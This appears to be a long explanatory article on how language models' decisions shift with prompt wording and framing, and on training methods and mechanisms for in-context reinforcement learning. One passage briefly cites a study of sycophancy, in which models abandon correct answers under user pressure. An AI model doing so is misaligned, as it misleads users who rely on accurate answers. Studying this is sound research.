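| New layout | QUESTION - Should I pay $300 to have my laptop repaired? There is an 80% chance that the repair will work. ANSWER - |
| Paraphrase | Question: A shop would fix my laptop for $300, and the odds that the fix works are 80%. Should I go ahead? Answer: |
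| New framing | Question: Should I pay $300 to have my laptop repaired? There is a 20% chance that the repair will not work. Answer: |

Layout includes capitalization, spacing and punctuation. A paraphrase gives the same information in different words without changing the emphasis. Framing keeps the outcomes and probabilities the same but emphasizes a different side of them, such as failure instead of success. The line between paraphrase and framing is blurry, and a writer who changes the emphasis can easily change a fact as well.

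### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of decisions for which a model's answer differs between two wordings of the same choice. Some flips would happen even if the wording stayed the same, because a model that samples its output can give different answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a model recommends the repair in 90% of its answers to one wording and 60% of its answers to another. One answer to each wording will differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). But two answers to the same wording can also differ. They do so 18% of the time for the first wording (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 48% for the second (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), an average of 33%. The change in wording therefore accounts for only 9 of the 42 percentage points.

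For a yes-or-no decision, this difference equals (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a yes under the two versions. Squaring makes moderate shifts look small. In the example, the recommendation rate fell by 30 points but the corrected flip rate is 9%, so a report should give both numbers. An experimenter can instead take a majority vote over many answers to each version. That removes most of the sampling noise, but it would show no flip here because most answers to each version favour the repair.

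### Early signs of fragility

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology experiments. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 chose A and 7, which is correct, although most people choose A and 4. When the researchers listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

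The card problem is famous, so GPT-3's training text may have included the answer. Some of the researchers' other edits are weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because they changed the question itself. In one, the researchers stated that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, then asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%, which is a bad answer but doesn't show that rewording a question changes GPT-3's response.

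In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing separators, spacing, capitals and item numbering. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Testing hundreds of layouts in full was impractical, so the researchers also treated layouts as the arms of a bandit and used Thompson sampling to search for the best and the worst. Across 320 layouts, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

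Layout could change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout about 14% of the time. Paraphrases also changed both the scores and the ranking of 20 models in a 2024 experiment with 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

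### Rigid scoring

Some of this apparent fragility came from the scoring. Many older tests looked for an answer in a fixed format, or compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer option. A model that answers correctly in an unexpected form gets no credit, and a new prompt can easily change the form of the answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rules and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's games, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point with the judge. For the four open models, using the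 judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

Good scoring doesn't require a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the usual scoring rules recognise equivalent expressions, and their results were about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity may come more from the scoring methods than from the models. That is convincing for average accuracy but less so for single decisions. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each set. The answers to the twelve templates were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The models always took the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain much of this. Average accuracy can stay the same when some answers change from right to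 wrong and others from wrong to right, but a user who asks only one of the questions may still get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

Twelve templates give the answer to each question many chances to change, so these shares would be higher with only two. The objection about scoring is also weaker when the model only has to choose A or B, as in most framing experiments.

### One vote, two descriptions

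Wang and Zhang (2026) found a very large framing effect in a hypothetical vote. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, they gave two descriptions of the vote to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times each at a temperature of 0.1. In both descriptions, people choose between A and B, and those who choose B die if too few others also choose B.

In the individual version, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than 50% choose B. In the collective version, everyone survives if more than 50% choose B, but the people who chose B die if more than 50% choose A. The models chose B in 4.3% of 1,640 answers to the individual version and 68.8% of 1,640 answers to the collective one. Unusable answers rose from 6% to 10%, which is too small an increase to explain the gap.

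| Model family | Chose B, individual version | Chose B, collective version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3 models) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% |

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, which is nearly true if the reader fills in what each leaves out. The individual version doesn't state that a majority for B saves everyone. The collective version doesn't state that A is safe, though this follows except in an exact tie, which it doesn't cover. It also omits the requirement that every living human vote.

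A more serious problem is that the outcome depends on how other people vote. If they read the same text, its wording is evidence about how they will vote. Someone who reads that everyone survives if most choose B can reasonably expect more votes for B than someone who first reads that A guarantees survival. Choosing B is then less dangerous, and it helps protect others who choose it. A reader who cares only about surviving should choose A in both versions, but one who also cares about the other voters could have a good reason to change their vote.

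The experiment also has only one wording of each version. The models answer the two texts very differently across twenty repetitions, but the cause could be the emphasis on the group, the missing promise that A is safe, or a single phrase.

### Value-laden stories

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared framing with ordinary paraphrase. Their test, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They had language models rewrite these in three ways. The first retells the scenario to stress certain values, such as security or free expression. The second makes one option's consequences sound immediate and the other's distant. The third describes one option more vividly.

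The researchers drew ten answers to each prompt and took the majority. They also measured flips caused by paraphrases, made by translating the text into another language and back. The first number in each cell is the flip rate with the new framing and the second is the flip rate with a paraphrase:

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
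| Timing | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Retelling the options in value-laden language changed the model's choice roughly twice as often as paraphrasing did, while vivid language had no more effect than paraphrasing. The researchers wrote the value-laden versions to favor the option the model had originally rejected, whereas a paraphrase doesn't normally favor either option.

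The facts probably did not stay the same, though. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator deciding whether to remove the post would treat these as different claims about what it contains. In another, the original scenario describes a disaster that might end civilization, which sacrificing a child would prevent. In the new version, the disaster is certain and the sacrifice is the only way to stop it. This example received the highest possible score in the quality check.

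The check was partly responsible. A language model rated how well each rewrite preserved the facts on a scale from 1 to 5, and a 3 was enough to pass, even though it meant that one or two minor details had changed. The value-laden versions averaged 4.4, against 4.9 for the other two kinds. For the timing versions, the judging model was instructed not to count a change in when something happens as a change of fact, although a careful reader should pay attention to such a change in an emergency. The timing versions flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions, compared with 42.2% for paraphrases.

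FRAGILE shows that slanted retelling can steer small models much more than neutral rewording, but it can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of changed facts.

Asking the models to be careful made them flip more often. Telling Llama to evaluate the situation objectively raised its overall flip rate from 28.6% to 50.7%, and asking it to reason first raised its flip rate for value-laden versions from 39.9% to 60.1%. The reasoning was limited to 150 tokens, so the second result is weak evidence about models that reason at length. Hwang and colleagues lowered Llama's overall rate to 13.2% by combining a prompt about the model's core values with changes to its internal activity.

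### Chances of success and chances of failure

The versions are closest to equivalent in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026), which uses 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to invest $8,000 of one's savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives the chance that the action leads to a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%), and the loss version gives the chance that it doesn't. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain at temperature 0.

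The answer changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version (1,301 of 2,153 changes), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681). GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often (63.3% of cases) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (21.6%). GPT-5 changed its answer in 33.4% of cases.

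To separate framing from random variation, Zhang and colleagues asked three of the models for three answers to each prompt, using 32 of the scenarios in more conversational wording. Even at temperature 0, repeated answers to the same version differed 7.1% of the time. Answers to different versions differed 34.3% of the time, so the framing added about 27 percentage points.

The numbers in each pair of versions match exactly, and two people checked every scenario for unintended differences. The framing might still be informative, because a person who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried, and an adviser could reasonably infer that failure would hurt them badly. The scenarios also often leave out how much the person stands to win or lose, so in many of them yes, no and uncertain are all defensible answers. The study measures only whether advice is consistent, which doesn't establish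 that the advice is good.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt lowered it to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. The second result was almost guaranteed because the gain and loss versions now contained the same sentence, so it doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. The remedy is still useful because software can rewrite a user's "40% chance that it fails" to include the 60% chance of success before passing it to the model.

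### Models that reason

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on choices between two gambles, asking each question ten times. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same answers when the two gambles swapped places, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 often changed their answers. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

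The result for order is solid, since swapping the options changes nothing else. The researchers also report that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but their gain and loss versions aren't the same choice. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. An agent that maximizes its average payoff should take the gamble in the first case ($4,000 against $3,500) and the certain loss in the second. An agent that dislikes risk might coherently take the certain amount both times, but it would receive the lowest possible score for consistency because the test measures how close an agent comes to maximizing the average payoff.

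This helps reconcile the result with the study of advice, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, changed its answer in 32.6% of cases. A model can calculate the answer to a gamble with stated payoffs, whatever the wording, but it can't calculate whether to invest in a friend's startup when the prompt doesn't give the possible profit.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In the voting experiment, models answering without visible reasoning chose B 5.4% of the time in the individual version and 81.1% in the collective one. With visible reasoning, the figures were 0.3% and 25.4%, a much smaller gap but still a large one. This comparison was exploratory, and differences between the models in the two groups may explain part of the reduction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score recorded attempts at a task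 from images. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrased instructions but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust, and larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrasing than smaller ones in the same family.

Paraphrasing a question may have little effect on a model's choice, even when the model does little reasoning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to attend to first, such as whether to see to an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It ran four models at their lowest thinking setting, four times per question, and found no statistically reliable shift in their choices. The study excluded every paraphrase that either of two judges considered flawed, so the finding applies to careful paraphrases, not to every way a user might word the question.

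### What a sound test does

A test of one decision needs several wordings of each version, because a single pair of texts differs in too many ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied their bandit prompts for similar reasons. Twelve wordings may sometimes be enough, since Hua and colleagues got about the same spread and rankings on ARC-Challenge from 12 templates as from more than 100. Someone also has to check the wordings for added facts, and the examples from FRAGILE suggest that a general quality score isn't strict enough for this. It would be better for people to read each version separately and write down the outcomes and probabilities it gives.

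Each wording also needs many repeated answers. If a model chooses B with probability p, the share of B in n answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that chooses B half the time under every wording, this is about 11 percentage points with 20 answers per wording. Among 12 wordings, the highest and lowest shares of B will then differ by about 36 points on average by chance. With 200 answers per wording, the average gap shrinks to about 12 points. An experimenter who collects only a few answers per wording and reports only the highest and lowest shares can therefore find a large effect even if wording has no effect.

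Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results over plausible layouts instead of the result for a single layout. The range shows how much the choice of wording could hurt results, but it tends to grow as more wordings are tested, so the standard deviation is better for comparing tests that use different numbers of wordings. The mean matters too, because a model that gives the same bad advice in every wording has no spread.

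A study can show that framing matters only if the difference between framings is clearly larger than the difference between wordings of the same framing. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) made a similar comparison for sycophancy, in which models give up correct answers under pressure from a user. It used four wordings for each kind of pressure. On a log-odds scale, the standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the standard deviation between wordings of the same kind.

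## Training models to learn better from their context

A better prompt can improve a model's choices, but a small change in wording may undo the improvement. A developer can also train the model on many small decision problems so that it adapts well to a new one after its weights are fixed.

This training has two loops. The inner loop is a single task, during which the weights stay the same and the record of actions and rewards grows. In the outer loop, the developer keeps drawing new tasks and adjusts the weights so that the inner loop goes better. The most direct version looks for the weights θ that maximize

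E_M[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

which is the total reward over T steps, averaged over tasks M. If the blue button were always the best, training would simply produce a network that presses blue. When the best button varies from task to task, no fixed preference earns much, and the network does better if its choices depend on the record.

### Reward for a whole trial

In the recurrent method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, a trial consists of several episodes of one task, such as two runs through the same maze. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. Its internal state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the whole trial.

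Counting reward over the whole trial gives the network a reason to explore early. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that exploring sooner lets the network earn more in later episodes. Duan and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 small mazes with two runs each, then fixed its weights and tested it on 1,000 new ones. Successful first runs took 52.4 steps on average, and successful second runs took 39.1. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8. Sometimes the network lost track of the target's location and searched for it again.

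On bandits with 50 arms and 500 rounds, their network earned less than the Gittins index when trained by reinforcement learning. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index's earnings. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, which is a good reason to train by imitation.

### Copying an algorithm while it learns

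Imitating an expert teaches a network what to do in familiar tasks but not how to improve in a new one. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had a network imitate a learner instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks, and save its whole history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones.
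2. Train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each action from the history before it.
3. Fix the weights and give the network a new task with an empty history, which it fills with its own actions and rewards.

The second step minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where n runs over the training tasks, h_{t−1} is the history so far, o_t is the current observation and a_t is the action the algorithm took. The actions get better over the course of a history, so a network can predict them well only if it predicts the improvement too.

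The network's context therefore has to cover enough of the history to show the improvement. In one test, the network needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. The training data also has to include the early, unskilled attempts. When Laskin and colleagues trained the network only on expert runs, it failed to explore in most tasks.

In a test called Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a room of 81 cells. During training, the network saw fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, but it still became nearly optimal on the rest.

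The network can learn faster than the algorithm it copies. If the developer keeps only every tenth episode of a history, performance improves about ten times as much between one remaining episode and the next, and the network learns to improve faster. The original algorithm reached a slightly higher final score but needed separate weights for each task.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, don't need a history of improvement. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) contains a sample of experience D from some task, a state s in that task and the best action a* in that state. The experience can come from random actions. The developer knows a* because the training tasks are artificial. Training minimizes

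E[Σ_j −log M_θ(a* | s, D_j)],

where D_j is the first j steps of the experience and M_θ gives the network's probability for each action. The result is a network that takes a record of any length, up to the longest in training, and estimates how likely each action is to be the best.

This loss doesn't reward exploration, but the network still explores if software draws its actions from these probabilities. Before any results, five buttons look alike, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 20% for each. The first presses are spread over the buttons, and later presses concentrate on one as evidence accumulates. Thompson sampling chooses actions the same way. Lee and colleagues proved that an ideally trained DPT matches Thompson sampling, but Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* that networks trained in practice deviate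 from it.

On new five-armed bandits, DPT had about as little regret as UCB and Thompson sampling, including at noise levels not used in training. Lee and colleagues also trained it to find invisible goals in a dark room and tested it on 20 goals not used in training. When given records of random wandering that had earned an average of 1.1 points, it earned 61.5.

DPT can outperform the algorithm that collected its training data. In one experiment, rewards followed a hidden linear formula, and the data came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use the formula. DPT nearly matched LinUCB, which received the relevant features from the start.

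The main difficulty is getting the labels. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, point out that DPT needs high-quality action labels, which nobody has for most real problems. Lee and colleagues lost little performance when they used the actions of an agent trained on each task as labels, but this still requires training an agent for every task.

### Teaching language models to copy UCB

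These networks started from random weights and could not process language. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) applied the imitation idea to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their benchmark, BanditBench, has 16 plain bandit tasks that vary in the number of arms (5 or 20), the arms' names (meaningless or descriptive) and the reward distribution (four kinds). It also has two contextual tasks, in which the model recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a user.

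One study recorded the choices of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm on bandit problems, wrote each record as text, and trained the model to predict the next choice. The loss was the negative log-probability of UCB's action given the text, much as in Algorithm Distillation. In some versions, the prompt also listed the estimated reward and exploration bonus that UCB adds together for each option, so that the model didn't have to calculate them.

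Nie and colleagues scored each method by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more reward over 30 runs.

| Model | Information in the prompt | Plain bandits | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, untrained | Raw record | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| | UCB's numbers | 32.2% | 46.4% |
| Flash, trained | Raw record | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| | UCB's numbers | 28.3% | 89.3% |
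| Pro, untrained | Raw record | 45.5% | 7.1% |
| | UCB's numbers | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| UCB or LinUCB | – | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The trained Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on both kinds of task. The best format differed between the two, and training with the wrong one helped little on plain bandits. (In one place the paper attributes the 28.3% to summaries of the record instead of UCB's numbers.) Schmied and colleagues also got good results by training a small Gemma 2 model on UCB's choices.

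All the test tasks were close to the training tasks. The film tasks used new users but the same films. For plain bandits, the largest difference was between training on an easy bandit with 5 arms and testing on hard ones with 20, where training raised the win rate from 34.0% to 48.4%. Training on a hard 20-armed bandit gave a better overall result on the benchmark (65.6%) than training on an easy 5-armed one (54.5%). Nie and colleagues suspect that the model partly overfits to the tasks it trains on.

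### Why a failed first attempt can be worth it

UCB provides good examples for a model to imitate in bandit problems, but no comparable algorithm exists for shopping on an unfamiliar website. Two recent methods require only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. They train a language model on its results over several attempts at the same task, as was done with recurrent networks in 2016.

Suppose a robot has to find a mug in one of ten closed drawers. It can take three steps per attempt, and the mug stays in the same drawer between attempts. It can open three drawers, which finds the mug 30% of the time. Or it can spend all three steps reading an inventory list in the next room, which guarantees that it fails this attempt but succeeds on the next.

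If the robot opens three drawers without success, it can try three of the other seven on its second attempt. The chance of finding the mug only then is 0.7 × 3/7 = 30%. Let a success be worth 1 point on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second:

| First attempt | Value of first attempt | Value of both attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Open three drawers | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 |
| Read the list | 0 | 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

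Training that scores each attempt separately favors opening drawers and gives the robot no reason to read the list. When training scores both attempts together, reading the list is better if a second-attempt success is worth more than 3/7 of a point.

### LaMer

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used this kind of reward in a method called LaMer. An action in attempt n receives credit for

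G = g_n + γ·g_{n+1} + γ²·g_{n+2} + …,

where g_n is the reward that follows it in the same attempt, the other terms are the rewards of later attempts, and γ is usually 0.6. Reading the list would thus receive 0.6 points of credit even though its own attempt failed. After a failure, the model writes a reflection for its next attempt, as in Reflexion, but here the reward of that attempt also trains the model to write better reflections.

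They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, with up to three attempts per task. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, each scored separately. These are the shares of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, with the best ordinary method for each game:

| | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% / 43.6% / 44.1% | 42.4% / 52.0% / 55.9% |
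| Minesweeper | 52.0% / 54.9% / 55.1% | 44.1% / 66.4% / 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73.4% / 74.6% / 75.2% | 67.8% / 84.4% / 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of a model that gives up some early success to gather information. But not all of the gain comes from exploration. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so the model must be improving there by correcting its plans. In Minesweeper, each attempt starts from the same position, so a player who hits a mine can avoid it next time.

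The reflections were often more useful than the full record. With reflections alone, the model solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 74.4% when it also saw its past moves and 69.5% when it saw only the moves. Training with this method took about twice as long as ordinary reinforcement learning, because the attempts have to run one after another.

Jiang and colleagues also tested kinds of task that were absent from training. In the household simulator ALFWorld, they trained the model to pick up, examine, clean and heat objects, then asked it to cool objects or move two objects. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of the time at moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These gains are real, but cooling an object in a fridge is very similar to heating one in a microwave, which the model had been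 trained to do.

### ORBIT

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. They then tested the models on two games that were not used in training: Maze, where the player sees only the neighboring cells, and Mastermind, where the player has to guess a secret code.

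The reward is the number of successes in three attempts. Each success counts in full, even if an earlier attempt also succeeded. For each task, training samples four sets of three attempts and makes the actions in the sets with above-average rewards more likely. The whole record stays in the context, and there is no separate reflection step.

The following table gives success rates on the third attempt for the model with 8 billion weights:

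| | Untrained | Ordinary training on the same games | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Larger models gained more, mostly on the later attempts. The version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, though GPT-5.2 is now several generations old. The scores in the comparison between model sizes are somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues picked each model's best version by its third-attempt success on the two test games. The figures in the table come from the end of training, so they don't have this problem.

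After failing its first attempt at a maze, the model trained with ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new cells on its second. The untrained model visited 1.64, and a model given ordinary training visited 4.11. Most of the extra exploration therefore came from practice on games in general, and ORBIT's larger advantage may be in how the model uses what it finds.

### Habits that fit a family of games

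All these methods may teach habits suited to the training tasks instead of a general ability to learn. Some networks did pick up such habits in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), which trained recurrent networks on a two-armed bandit in which one arm's payout was certain. If exploring the other arm was worthwhile, the networks learned to do it, and if not, they learned to choose the certain arm every time. Near the boundary between these cases, some networks explored while others with the same training never did.

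Laskin and colleagues found something similar with ten-armed bandits. The good arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. Duan and colleagues' recurrent method did well on bandits like those in training but failed on the reversed ones. Learning from reward encourages a network to use any regularity in its training tasks, including one that later disappears. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB on both kinds of bandit, probably because it had copied UCB, which tries every arm regardless of its number.

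The theory behind DPT has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues assume that no task is more than C times as common in testing as in training, and their bound on regret grows in proportion to C. If a test task never occurs in training, no finite C exists and the bound guarantees nothing. Dong and colleagues assume that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. DPT also succeeded on unseen goals, which the guarantee doesn't cover, but those goals were in the same kind of room.

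ORBIT is the strongest evidence against the objection, though its two tests differ in how much they prove. Mastermind is similar to Wordle in that the player guesses a hidden sequence, but its feedback gives only how many parts are right or misplaced, not which ones. Each attempt allows three guesses at a code with 120 possibilities, so a model that carries its deductions over to the next attempt has a large advantage. ORBIT's 38-point gain over ordinary training shows that the model learned to do this, but in a game much like one it had practised.

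Maze is a better test of generality because none of the training games involves finding a route. Ordinary training on those games already raised success from 22% to 45%, and counting all three attempts added another 10 points. With 256 mazes, the standard error of that 10-point gain is about 4 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

These results suggest that a model can learn a fairly general habit of using a failed attempt to improve the next one, which is useful even if it falls short of a general ability to learn. But in ORBIT, the hidden maze or code stays the same between attempts, and the feedback is always accurate. The prompt also tells the model that the task stays the same and that it should use what it learned earlier, so the model doesn't have to find out whether old lessons still apply.

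A harder test would change the maze between some attempts without warning, or penalize a failed first attempt so heavily that exploring isn't worthwhile. It would also include the five-button bandit. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested their models on bandits, so it is unknown whether training across attempts reduces suffix failures.

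## What inside a fixed network does the learning

Models trained with LaMer or ORBIT do better on their third attempt than on their first, although their weights no longer change. The improvement must come from the activations, the numbers that the network computes from its context each time it runs.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which represent every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and process these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block begins with an attention layer, which adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Earlier rewards can therefore influence a later choice only through attention.

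Researchers disagree about what the network computes from its context. Some think it works out which familiar task the context belongs to, and others think it carries out a miniature version of training.

### Recognising a familiar task

A model trained to predict text has to infer what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows a name. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) call such a hidden property of a document its concept, and argue that models infer the concept of a prompt in the same way. GPT-3 continues "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The prompt is not a normal biography, but both of its examples point to the same concept.

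In their account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts c, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt).

Bayes' rule weights each concept by its probability given the prompt, which is proportional to the concept's prior probability times the probability that it would produce the prompt.

Suppose there are only two candidates, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and the second is nine times as common in the training text. Suppose also that a nationality follows the name 50% of the time under the first concept and 5% of the time under the second. Each example with a nationality then multiplies the odds by ten:

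| Examples seen | Odds of nationality against occupation | Probability of nationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

Random rewards are much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has the information that one of the five buttons pays with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4, and has narrowed the best one down to blue or purple. Each blue press that pays multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so two of them raise the probability that blue is best from 50% to only 69%. Pressing red, green or yellow changes nothing, because those buttons pay with probability 0.4 in either case.

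Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the model fits its training text perfectly, that the concept behind the prompt occurs in that text, and that this concept differs enough from the others to outweigh the ways the prompt is unlike the training text. They also trained small networks on artificial documents, and these learned from context only when the documents contained hidden concepts. But larger networks learned better from context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

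The theory helps explain why examples with random labels can still be useful. The inputs alone show which task the model faces. Xie and colleagues also proved that longer examples reduce errors even when the concepts are hard to tell apart. Wies, Levine and Shashua used a different theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) and reached a similar conclusion. They found that when the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, in-context learning mostly identifies a task rather than learning it.

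For a bandit, identifying a known task is almost the same as learning a new one. The family of known tasks would have to include every combination of payouts, and identifying the right combination is the same as learning what each button pays. A task outside the family is a harder case, because its probability starts at zero and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

### A training step inside attention

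An attention layer computes three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by taking their dot product, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then adds up the earlier tokens' values, using the dot products as weights. Standard attention first converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to 1, a step called softmax. Linear attention skips this step, which makes it easier to analyse.

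Suppose each earlier token holds an input x_i and its correct output y_i, and the current token holds a new input x. If the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the outputs y_i and the query is x, linear attention returns

Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

Now train a linear model, which predicts w · x, on the same N examples. Its loss is L(w) = (1/2N) Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)². Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

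w = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i,

so the prediction for x is (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x). This is what attention returned, multiplied by a constant.

Under the rule "twice the first number minus the second", the input (1, 0) has output 2, and (0, 1) has output −1. Given these two examples and the new input (3, 1), attention returns 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct.

One step isn't always enough. If the second example is instead (1, 1) with output 1, the rule is unchanged and the correct output for (0, 1) is −1. Attention returns 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which has the wrong sign. Gradient descent with η/N = 0.5 also starts with the wrong sign, but its predictions after one, two and three steps are 0.5, 0 and −0.125, and they continue towards −1.

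This only shows that attention could do gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces a layer that does. They trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems, usually with ten examples each, and never repeated a problem. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions, including for inputs on a different scale. The error also stayed the same when the researchers blended the trained weights with weights they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers learned a method that improved on plain gradient descent.

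These were small networks without softmax, trained only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models use similar mechanisms, but expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

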